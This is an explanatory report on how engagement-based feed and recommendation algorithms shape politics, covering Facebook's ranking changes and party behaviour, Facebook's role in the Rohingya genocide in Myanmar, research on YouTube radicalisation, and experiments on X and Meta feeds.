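### From tone to policy

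A party that posts more attacks has adapted to the algorithm, which is a second-order consequence. If it also changes its policies, the effects reach voters who have never opened Facebook, which is a third-order consequence. According to an internal Facebook document that Milli and colleagues quote, European parties felt that the change had forced them to be more negative, "leading them into more extreme policy positions".

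The evidence for this step is the weakest in the chain. It consists of what unnamed parties told Facebook, and the published accounts give no example of a policy that changed. A much better test would compare how manifestos changed after 2018 in parties that relied heavily on Facebook and in parties that did not.

The ranking could also make politics more extreme by helping parties that are already extreme to grow, even if no party changes its positions. The far-right Confederation in Poland formed in late 2018 and won 7 per cent of the vote a year later. By 2021 it had 664,000 followers on Facebook, more than any other Polish party. Its social media chief, Tomasz Grabarczyk, attributed 70 per cent of its success to Facebook. His figure is a guess, and his job was to run the party's page. The Confederation also had unusually young and energetic supporters.

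Facebook replied that political division is older than its ranking change. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The company cited research finding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, argued that Facebook is not the chief cause of polarisation because polarisation is not rising everywhere Facebook is popular.

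This is a good argument against blaming Facebook for most political division, but Facebook could still deepen existing divisions. The company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded anger and that publishers and parties had noticed.

Zuckerberg added that promoting anger for profit would be illogical, because advertisers do not want their ads next to angry content. The internal documents fit a less deliberate explanation, in which Facebook wanted more interaction, anger produced some of it, and managers hesitated to lose that interaction by reducing the anger.

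### Ranking as selection

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that feeds change what people post, an effect missed in the usual debates about whether feeds change readers' beliefs. Engagement ranking, which Clementson calls a "selection environment", rewards some messages. People who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone.

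On this view, a feed could do serious damage even if experiments on its readers find little effect. In experiments during the 2020 US election, for instance, changing users' feeds had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. But both groups in such an experiment see posts written for the ordinary ranking, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal any harm they share.

Clementson's article is a commentary, not a measurement, and the Facebook case supports it unevenly. Selection does not require anyone to learn, so harsh posts could win a larger audience without every party becoming harsher. That would fit Sotrender's finding that negative posts gained shares while Law and Justice became more positive. A controller can change the ranking weights overnight, but a party can keep the followers it gained under the old ones.

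### Warnings and fixes

In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

That warning was about bad posts getting through, not about parties changing how they campaigned. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. Facebook may therefore not have foreseen at launch that parties would adapt. It knew of the effect after the April 2019 report, so its later decisions are better described as discounting or tolerating it.

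Several proposals dealt with reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting the spread of posts beyond the original author's friends and followers. In the spring of 2020 Facebook removed the downstream boost from political and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other content. She reported afterwards that he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the metric that had helped to cause the problem.

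The limited version missed many political posts in countries at risk of violence because the software failed to identify them. An internal Facebook note therefore proposed removing the boost from all content. Facebook was already making changes in a few such countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In August 2021 it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political content.

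Besides engagement, political concerns were an obstacle. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an internal post from August 2019 about a plan to favour higher-quality news. According to the post, Facebook decided not to reduce the flow of low-quality news because it feared accusations of bias against conservatives. The company had earlier said that it never withheld a change because of its effect on any one party.

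Another safeguard failed for a technical reason. When the software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's ranking score. An average post scored a few hundred points, so this usually pushed it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Half of that was still enough to put a post at the top, so the demotion could fail on some of the posts that the algorithm was promoting most strongly.

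The most visible dispute concerned the angry reaction. Facebook cut its weight in stages:

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Other emoji reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Also 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | Also 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | Also 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rose to 2 |

In April 2019, between the first two cuts, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew an unusually large share of angry reactions. By July employees were proposing to count several reactions the same as a like or not at all, because "angry", "wow" and "haha" were more common on toxic posts and misinformation. Managers stopped a worldwide version of this change at the last minute. An employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution because it preferred not to treat some emotions as worth less than others.

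Some staff hesitated on principle. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another noted that anger-provoking posts might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Reactions also meant different things in different countries. In Myanmar, where hate speech on Facebook had contributed to deadly violence, people took a "haha" under a serious post as an insult.

Further research in 2020 found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their posts, and Facebook made the last two cuts that year. Public relations influenced the final number. In July 2020, staff asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend to outsiders.

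After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users received less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off, which would mean Facebook had spent more than a year trying to avoid a drop in activity that would not have happened.

Facebook changed other things at the same time, so the result is less clear-cut. It raised the value of the "love" and "sad" reactions and stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth as much as 15 likes. It was also limiting political content before the November election. Merrill and Oremus do not describe how the data scientists separated the effect of the angry reaction from these changes.

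The angry reaction may also have received more attention than its share of the points justified. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post's article for leaving readers with the impression that Facebook had promoted anger, and still did, because division was good for business. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced only about 2 billion points a week, against 63 billion from likes. In the invented example, if all 40 reactions to the post about the mayor were angry, giving them a weight of zero would lower its score from 1,170 to 970, still above the wedding post's 360.

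## Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's west. Soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned whole villages, and hundreds of thousands fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held Myanmar responsible for genocide, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Responsible for Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

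Hatred of the Rohingya had spread on Facebook for years before the killings, while the company had no office in Myanmar and few people who could read Burmese. Facebook's 2018 ranking change came after the killings began, so it cannot have caused them, but the earlier feed also favoured posts that drew reactions.

Facebook may have contributed in three ways. The army used it for propaganda, the company moderated it weakly, and the feed may have shown hateful posts to more people because users responded to them. There is strong evidence for the first two, but the third is mainly inferred from how the feed worked in general.

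Much of the evidence comes from three inquiries. The first is the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018). Facebook commissioned the second, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies. The third, Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), took up the UN mission's call for an independent examination of Facebook's role.

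| Inquiry | Evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission | 875 interviews with victims and witnesses, satellite images, authenticated documents and videos | The government did not let the mission in, and Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar |
| BSR | About 60 consultations, two visits to Myanmar, company documents, interviews with Facebook staff | Facebook paid for the work, and BSR did not judge how well the company enforced its rules |
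| Amnesty International | Interviews with Rohingya people, leaked Facebook documents | No measurement of what the feed showed people in Myanmar |

### How Facebook became the main route to the internet

In 2009 less than 1 per cent of Myanmar's people had a smartphone or home internet. The country began to open up in 2011 and later let private firms sell mobile service. Millions of people went online within a few years, most of them on phones with Facebook preinstalled. According to BSR, shopkeepers often set up the account as well, and some later used the password to extort money from the customer.

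By January 2018 Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar, roughly the country's total number of internet users. Ministries and town governments without websites had Facebook pages. People who had grown up under censorship used Facebook to read about democracy and human rights and to hold officials to account.

Facebook had no real rival in Myanmar as a place for public news, though the common remark that it "is the internet" there is slightly exaggerated. More than half the population was still offline. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018) reported that more people used the messaging app Viber (35 per cent of the population) than Facebook (27 per cent), but Viber mainly carries private messages.

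Facebook's feed could work in Myanmar with little adaptation. A like counts the same in any language, so the software could rank Burmese posts that almost nobody at the company could read. Moderation is harder to bring to a new country because it requires reviewers who can tell a slur from an ordinary word, software that can process the script, and a reporting form that users understand. A company can therefore have a working feed in a new country years before it has working safeguards, and its usual metrics, such as the number of users, will look excellent in the meantime.

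Most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a font that encodes Burmese characters differently from Unicode, the international standard. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) explained on Facebook's behalf that this made it harder for software to detect harmful posts and for users to report them.

### Few reviewers and many warnings

Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. By the time BSR finished its assessment in 2018, Facebook had more than 60 staff working on Myanmar. By that November it had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of the country's languages, still only about one for every 200,000 users.

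In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's own systems found only 13 per cent of the hate speech that it acted on in Myanmar, and the company relied on users to report the rest. Two Rohingya women who sued the company allege that people could post in Burmese but had to report posts through an English interface (*Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 2026).

Moderation could also silence the victims. Rohingya activists complained in 2017 that Facebook was removing their posts, according to Quartz's *In Myanmar, Facebook has now turned into a beast, UN investigators say*.

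Facebook had plenty of warning. Victoire Rio's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* lists deadly clashes between Buddhists and Muslims in four places in 2013 and 2014. Local organisations had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. One person told BSR that Facebook took real action only after four years of appeals, when an open letter from these groups attracted attention. Another complained, "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us."

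In August 2018, a Reuters investigation found that Facebook had failed to act promptly on many warnings that posts were fuelling attacks on minorities, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook says human rights report shows it should do more in Myanmar*. The UN mission also called the company's response "slow and ineffective", though it saw some improvement in 2018.

Yanghee Lee, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, said that Facebook had become a "beast" and "not what it originally intended". Nobody suggests that Facebook wanted the violence, but it had been warned of the danger many times. It is less clear who inside the company received the warnings and how they weighed them. Managers may have discounted the risk, or understood it and left the safeguards as they were.

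### The army's propaganda

The army spent years spreading hate propaganda and false news on Facebook, according to a New York Times investigation that Transcend summarises. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examines the military's part in more detail. The Mechanism, a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions, studied posts on 43 pages from July to December 2017. That period includes the 55 days before 25 August, when a Rohingya armed group attacked and the army began what it called clearance operations.

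Facebook had already removed all 43 pages in August 2018. They are a good sample for studying how the propaganda worked, but not for estimating how much of the country's hate speech came from the army. The extremist monk Ashin Wirathu and Buddhist nationalist groups also had large followings.

Some of the propaganda was open. In September 2017 the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that "race cannot be swallowed by the ground but only by another race". The UN mission concluded that the authorities had fostered a climate in which hate speech thrived, online and offline.

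A second-order consequence of bringing Facebook to Myanmar was that propagandists adapted to a new medium with a huge audience. They didn't need a ranking algorithm for this, because a feed that showed the newest posts first would still have delivered the army's posts to everyone who followed its pages.

### Did the ranking spread the hatred further?

Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had contributed to the harm they suffered. The lawsuit makes a similar claim about the ranking Facebook introduced in 2009 and alleges that likes and comments encouraged people to write more hateful posts.

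This is plausible, because Facebook's researchers later found the same pattern among publishers and political parties in other countries. But leaked documents about the feed in general can't show how many people in Myanmar saw a hateful post because of its ranking. BSR recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spread there, which interviews could not reveal.

Some harmful content must have spread without much help from Facebook's ranking algorithm. Most people in Myanmar shared a post by copying its text into a new one instead of pressing the share button, so each copy had to attract its own reactions. Rumours also spread through secret groups and direct messages on Facebook Messenger. Copying also made moderation harder, because removing the original post left the copies in place.

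UN investigators did not settle how far Facebook contributed to the violence, though they are often cited as if they had. In March 2018 the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). In its report six months later, the mission was more cautious, calling the role of social media significant and asking for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. Neither statement distinguishes the effect of Facebook's ranking algorithm from the effects of the rest of the platform.

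Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018) points to a study of attacks on refugees in Germany, which suggested that Facebook made ordinary people more prone to xenophobic violence. That study strengthens the general case against Facebook, but Germany, unlike Myanmar, had no army waging a campaign against the people being attacked.

### How much local history explains

Persecution of the Rohingya is much older than Facebook. Military governments left most of them stateless, restricted their travel and marriages, and drove many from their homes in the 1970s and 1990s. In 2012, when most people in Myanmar were still offline, two waves of violence killed at least 192 people in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived. The UN mission found that nationalist politicians, monks and officials had created the conditions for the violence through publications, rallies and boycotts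 of Muslim shops.

The army committed most of the crimes, and its units acted under a single command. Soldiers ordered to burn villages do not need Facebook to persuade them. Facebook is more likely to have influenced the civilians who joined in and the public whose approval the army wanted. The mission observed that the army had become more popular with the Buddhist majority and had used the crisis to present itself as the nation's protector.

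BSR warned against overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses, because attention to the company could distract from the government and the army. Facebook paid for BSR's assessment, and Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) dismissed it as "anodyne". But the UN mission, which Facebook did not pay for, also put the main blame on the army.

Facebook could have contributed to the violence even though the conflict had older causes. Most of the Rohingya and Rakhine Buddhists who spoke to the mission said that relations between their communities had been good before 2012, so old prejudice alone does not explain why neighbours turned on each other. The International Court of Justice held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts, according to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026). This supports the view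 that speech contributed to the violence, whether people encountered it in a sermon, a newspaper or a social media feed.

No study isolates how much Facebook's algorithm contributed to the violence. A researcher would need Facebook's records from 2017 to measure how often the feed showed people hateful posts that they would not have seen in a chronological feed. Linking that exposure to violence would require a further comparison, for instance between similar districts that got mobile internet at different times, and the army's choice of targets would complicate it.

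### Facebook's admission and later measures

In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 military individuals and organisations. In November it published BSR's assessment, and Warofka wrote that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence. This admission covered the company's failure to stop those people, but not any part the ranking may have played in spreading their posts.

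Some of the new measures did change how Facebook ranked posts. It began to show violent and dehumanising posts to fewer people while reviewers examined them, and planned to do the same with sensational posts. Facebook evidently believed that the feed affected how far such posts spread, but we can infer little from this about the size of the effect in 2017.

The company also started removing false information that could contribute to imminent violence. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar, and its own systems found 63 per cent of them, up from 13 per cent at the end of 2017. These figures don't include hate speech that Facebook missed.

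Lee later reported that military-linked institutions were still spreading hate speech on Facebook, according to The Irrawaddy. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* tracked more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, a year after Facebook announced it would reduce some moderation. About half of the Facebook posts disappeared during the monitoring. Most of the others stayed up even after the researchers reported them.

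### The courts

Two Rohingya women sued Meta in 2021, seeking at least $150 billion on behalf of a large group of victims. Their lawsuit concerns violence at the beginning of the 2010s, as Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, so it would not have directly tested Facebook's role in the 2017 campaign. A district court dismissed it because they sued too late.

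On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. Under the court's earlier decisions, recommending posts counts as publishing, even when the user has not asked for them. The judges noted that the women did not plausibly allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. Treating all posts alike helped Meta in court, but it could also lead a feed to spread hatred without anyone at the company intending it.

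The complaint about the English reporting form might have fared better, because the same court had ruled in 2025 that Section 230 does not bar every claim about reporting tools. But the women's lawyers barely argued the point on appeal, and the judges held that the women had forfeited it.

The judges accepted the allegations as true for the appeal, so they did not decide whether Facebook had contributed to the violence. All three wrote or joined opinions saying that their court had stretched Section 230 too far. The women then asked for a rehearing by 11 judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that Meta opposed the request in June. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), another panel cited the case in November when it rejected a claim about Instagram's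 recommendations under Section 230.

Efforts outside the American courts have also won little for victims. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has guidelines for multinational companies. Rohingya refugees filed a complaint against Facebook under these guidelines, asking it to pay for education in the camps. Amnesty International found in 2022 that Meta had still provided no effective remedy. In Kenya, a man whose father was murdered during Ethiopia's civil war sued Meta in 2022, alleging that Facebook had promoted posts calling for the killing. No court had heard the case by August 2026, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026).

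AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) reports that The Gambia's case against Myanmar was the first in which the International Court of Justice condemned a state for genocide. Facebook began giving data to UN investigators in 2020, but The Gambia criticised the company's handling of records in 2021. The court hears disputes only between states, so its judgment does not determine whether Meta owes the Rohingya anything.

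## YouTube's recommendations and the fear of radicalisation

Researchers have studied the effect of YouTube's recommendations far more thoroughly than that of Facebook's ranking in Myanmar. By 2018 a former engineer, journalists and academics were arguing that YouTube drew ordinary viewers towards ever more extreme videos. Studies of real viewers and automated accounts have since found little sign of this on a large scale. But most of them cover the period after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so they are weaker evidence about the system the critics described.

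### From clicks to watch time

In March 2012 YouTube switched from clicks to watch time when choosing suggested videos, and in October it announced the same change for search. It said it wanted suggestions that increased a viewer's total watching time, including time spent on videos watched after the suggested one.

YouTube reasoned that people who watched more were happier with what they had found. It also expected more viewing to earn more money for the people who made the videos. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, add that longer sessions gave YouTube more chances to show advertisements.

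Softpedia reported that the average time people spent on each video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95 after the change. YouTube later looked for more direct evidence that viewers were happy. A spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said that in 2016 it changed the recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

### The accusation

Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on the recommendations in 2010, became one of their best-known critics. "Watch time was the priority", he told the Guardian in an interview quoted by Katzowitz. He argued that this priority made YouTube more likely to recommend conspiracy videos, such as those about a flat earth or about vaccines and autism, according to VICE News' *How YouTube’s algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories*. If people who believe in conspiracies watch for longer than others, a system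 trained to increase watch time will learn to offer their favourite videos more widely.

Others added the idea of escalation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes two influential versions from 2018. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. YouTube, she wrote, might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The Wall Street Journal found that YouTube typically echoed a viewer's political bias, often with more extreme videos. Both made claims about what people saw, and Tufekci also made one about what they came to believe.

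Early research seemed to support the critics. *Systematic review* covered seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated YouTube's recommendations. One of the seven found that viewers could get from a video made to counter extremism to an extremist one in two clicks, though few people may actually follow that path.

Chaslot also ran AlgoTransparency, a project that collected YouTube's recommendations from outside the company. When YouTube said it could not reproduce the results, Chaslot replied that it could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends (The Next Web, 2019), but YouTube did not do so.

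### The 2019 changes

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change applied to less than 1 per cent of videos, which stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

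To identify these videos, YouTube collected up to nine opinions on each video in a sample and asked doctors about medical claims. Engineers then trained software on the verdicts. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that by the autumn, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70 per cent.

This figure comes from YouTube and leaves out viewing by subscribers. If it is right, recommendations had previously led non-subscribers to spend more than three times as long on these videos. The critics were therefore right that the ranking affected how much people watched some harmful content. But YouTube did not publish the number of hours or people behind the percentage, and someone who watches a flat-earth video has not necessarily become a political extremist.

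An earlier change also makes the original system hard to study. In 2017 YouTube limited recommendations of supremacist videos and disabled features such as comments on them, which cut their views by 80 per cent on average, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*.

### What people watched from 2016 to 2019

Only one of the main tests relies mostly on data from before the 2019 changes. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. They sorted 974 political channels from far left to far right, with a separate category for "anti-woke" channels. These channels oppose progressive social movements, and some critics considered them a gateway to the far right.

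The audience that mainly watched far-right channels was tiny and did not grow. Yet far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 per cent in 2016 to 0.30 per cent in 2019, so the people who watched them were watching more. The share for anti-woke videos grew faster, from 0.31 to 1.02 per cent. In an average month, 2 per cent of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right one, while 6 per cent of the far-right audience moved to the anti-woke one.

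The researchers also checked which page people had visited just before each video:

| Previous page | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% |
| A site outside YouTube | 41% | 34% |
| YouTube's homepage | 8% | 11% |
| A channel's page | 7% | 3% |
| Search | 6% | 10% |
| Other | 2% | 2% |

An algorithm also chooses the videos on the homepage, so recommendations could account for about 44 per cent of far-right views, or somewhat more because the records can misattribute videos that open in background tabs. That share is large, but smaller than the 51 per cent for left-leaning videos. If recommendations especially pushed people towards the far right, we would expect the far-right share to be larger.

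If recommendations led viewers to far-right videos step by step, those videos should also have become more common towards the end of long sessions, but they were slightly more common at the beginning. This test would miss a drift that took months, and the data did not include videos that YouTube recommended but people ignored. Hosseinmardi and colleagues caution that their results apply to the whole population and reveal little about individuals or small groups.

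### Who watches extremist channels

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used data from 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record both what they watched and what YouTube recommended to them between July and December 2020. Six per cent watched at least one video from an extremist channel, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke. Most of them watched very little, and 0.6 per cent of participants, the equivalent of about seven people, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on these channels.

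About 85 per cent of views of extremist videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Viewers also tended to have expressed hostility towards women in a 2018 survey. This suggests that the attitudes came before the viewing, although YouTube could already have influenced those attitudes by then.

Chen and colleagues defined the popular term "rabbit hole" precisely by adding conditions one at a time. Their definition includes "alternative" channels, which are less extreme than extremist channels and try to make discredited views respectable.

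| Condition, added to those above | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel is of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Viewer does not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Viewer subscribes to no channel of its type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 per cent of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel. The same share of YouTube's whole audience could still be many people, but each case is a single video view and may not have changed anyone's mind.

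The definition also excludes people who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. Someone whom YouTube radicalised in 2017 would appear in this study as a subscriber who sought out extremist videos. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most susceptible people may have been radicalised before 2019.

### Accounts that follow the recommendations

A viewing history mixes what YouTube offers with what the viewer chooses. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, copied the histories of 125 real viewers, 93 of whom had a far-right news diet. For each viewer, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then continued with the next 60 videos the person had really watched. The other three followed fixed rules: take the top suggestion in the sidebar,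 take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated

effect of the viewer's preferences = partisanship of the viewer's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

Under all three rules, viewers watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have given them. The difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

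The subtraction treats a viewer's preferences as independent of YouTube, but years of recommendations may have helped form them. Viewers may also have picked the most partisan videos from a list YouTube supplied. The experiment is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that people who passively followed the recommendations in early 2023 would have ended up with more moderate videos.

Another audit found that accounts with very left-wing or very right-wing histories received one-sided recommendations from the start, and that these became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed them. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) scored videos from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right. The average score of the recommended videos rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for the right-wing accounts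 and moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the left-wing ones.

### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of recommendations on beliefs in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. In the first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations shared the previous video's political slant in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version.

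The slanted version raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12. People's opinions barely changed. The main exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

The treatment was mild, which makes the result less surprising. A shift of 12 percentage points over four choices amounts to about half a video per person. In the stronger fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The escalating sequences had no additional effect on their opinions.

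In the first three experiments people spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, while the critics worried about months or years of viewing. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which are closest to the original fear of radicalisation. Someone who doesn't change their mind about the minimum wage after a few videos might still be vulnerable to a conspiracy theory they had never heard before.

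### The supply of videos

These tests mostly take the available videos as given, so they cannot detect whether video makers adapt to the recommendations, as publishers did to Facebook's ranking.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) offers rare evidence on video makers. It combines a year of Americans' viewing histories with surveys from August 2021 and August 2022 about support for illegal or violent political action. The study compared 52 people whose support had risen sharply with 286 whose views had changed little. Channels that the first group watched unusually heavily used 39.8 per cent more angry language than channels it watched less than expected.

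Much of that gap may reflect subject matter, because 70 per cent of the angrier channels covered news and politics, compared with 34 per cent of the others. A rise in anger in new videos also predicted a rise in anger in what the first group watched about three days later, and a rise in anger in what they watched predicted a rise in new videos. But 52 viewers cannot have made CNN's or Fox News's videos angrier, so video makers and viewers may both have been reacting to events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

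A French audit is also hard to interpret, mainly because of supply. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent automated browsers with no viewing history to YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times before the 2022 presidential election. Each browser opened a random video and let autoplay choose the next four. YouTube recommended videos by far-left and far-right political figures more than 100,000 times, and videos by figures from the moderate left, centre and moderate right fewer than 1,500 times. The totals differ between the paper's analyses, but the gap is very large in all of them.

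The imbalance was present from the first video and grew only slightly afterwards. Viewing history cannot explain it, because the browsers had none. But the politicians at the extremes may have posted many more videos, and Figeac and colleagues could not separate the effect of that from any bias in the algorithm. Their far-left category also includes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a leading presidential candidate, so these recommendations are not comparable to recommendations of white supremacists.

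### How much of the claim survives

The claim that YouTube was radicalising ordinary viewers in large numbers does not fit the evidence. If it had been, the far-right audience should have grown between 2016 and 2019, when critics were raising the alarm, but browsing data show no such growth. The evidence against mass radicalisation is stronger for the years since 2019, because several different methods support the same conclusion. However, nearly all the viewing data come from desktop computers, and many people watch on their phones.

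Recommendations may still have radicalised a small share of viewers. By YouTube's own account, they led people to misinformation before 2019, and they continue to supply small, committed audiences with more of what they already watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos in an average month between 2016 and 2019. If recommendations radicalised even one in a hundred of them, that would be a serious harm, and none of these studies could have detected it. Outsiders cannot now run the missing experiment on the earlier system because they cannot recreate it.

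The critics identified a real incentive but overestimated how many people it would affect. YouTube wrongly assumed that watch time measured satisfaction well enough. In WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop*, Chaslot called the consequences of the work on watch time "unintended—but not unpredictable". He also admitted that the work had "seemed harmless" at the time, so his account is not evidence that managers ignored a warning when they made watch time the new target.

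## X's feed algorithm and its lasting effect on political opinions

In 2023, a research team switched some X users from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and others from the ranked feed to the chronological one. Within seven weeks, the users moved to the ranked feed had more conservative opinions on several issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Leaving the ranked feed had no detectable effect on opinions. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a study by another team, also found no measurable change in attitudes after switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. A ranked feed's effects on opinions may therefore persist after people stop using it, and if so, experiments that only remove the ranked feed will miss them.

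### The Facebook and Instagram experiment

Guess and colleagues worked with Meta and recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking.

People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their views on political issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

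Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short for such effects. They also pointed out that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm could influence what those friends passed on. This interference would make the two groups more alike.

Meta and its academic partners disagreed about how to interpret the results. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the results added to research finding little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Talia Stroud, who co-led the academic team, said this was "not the statement we would make", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

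### Emergency changes during the study

Another dispute concerned the ranked feed used as the comparison. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used other data from Meta to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in this period.

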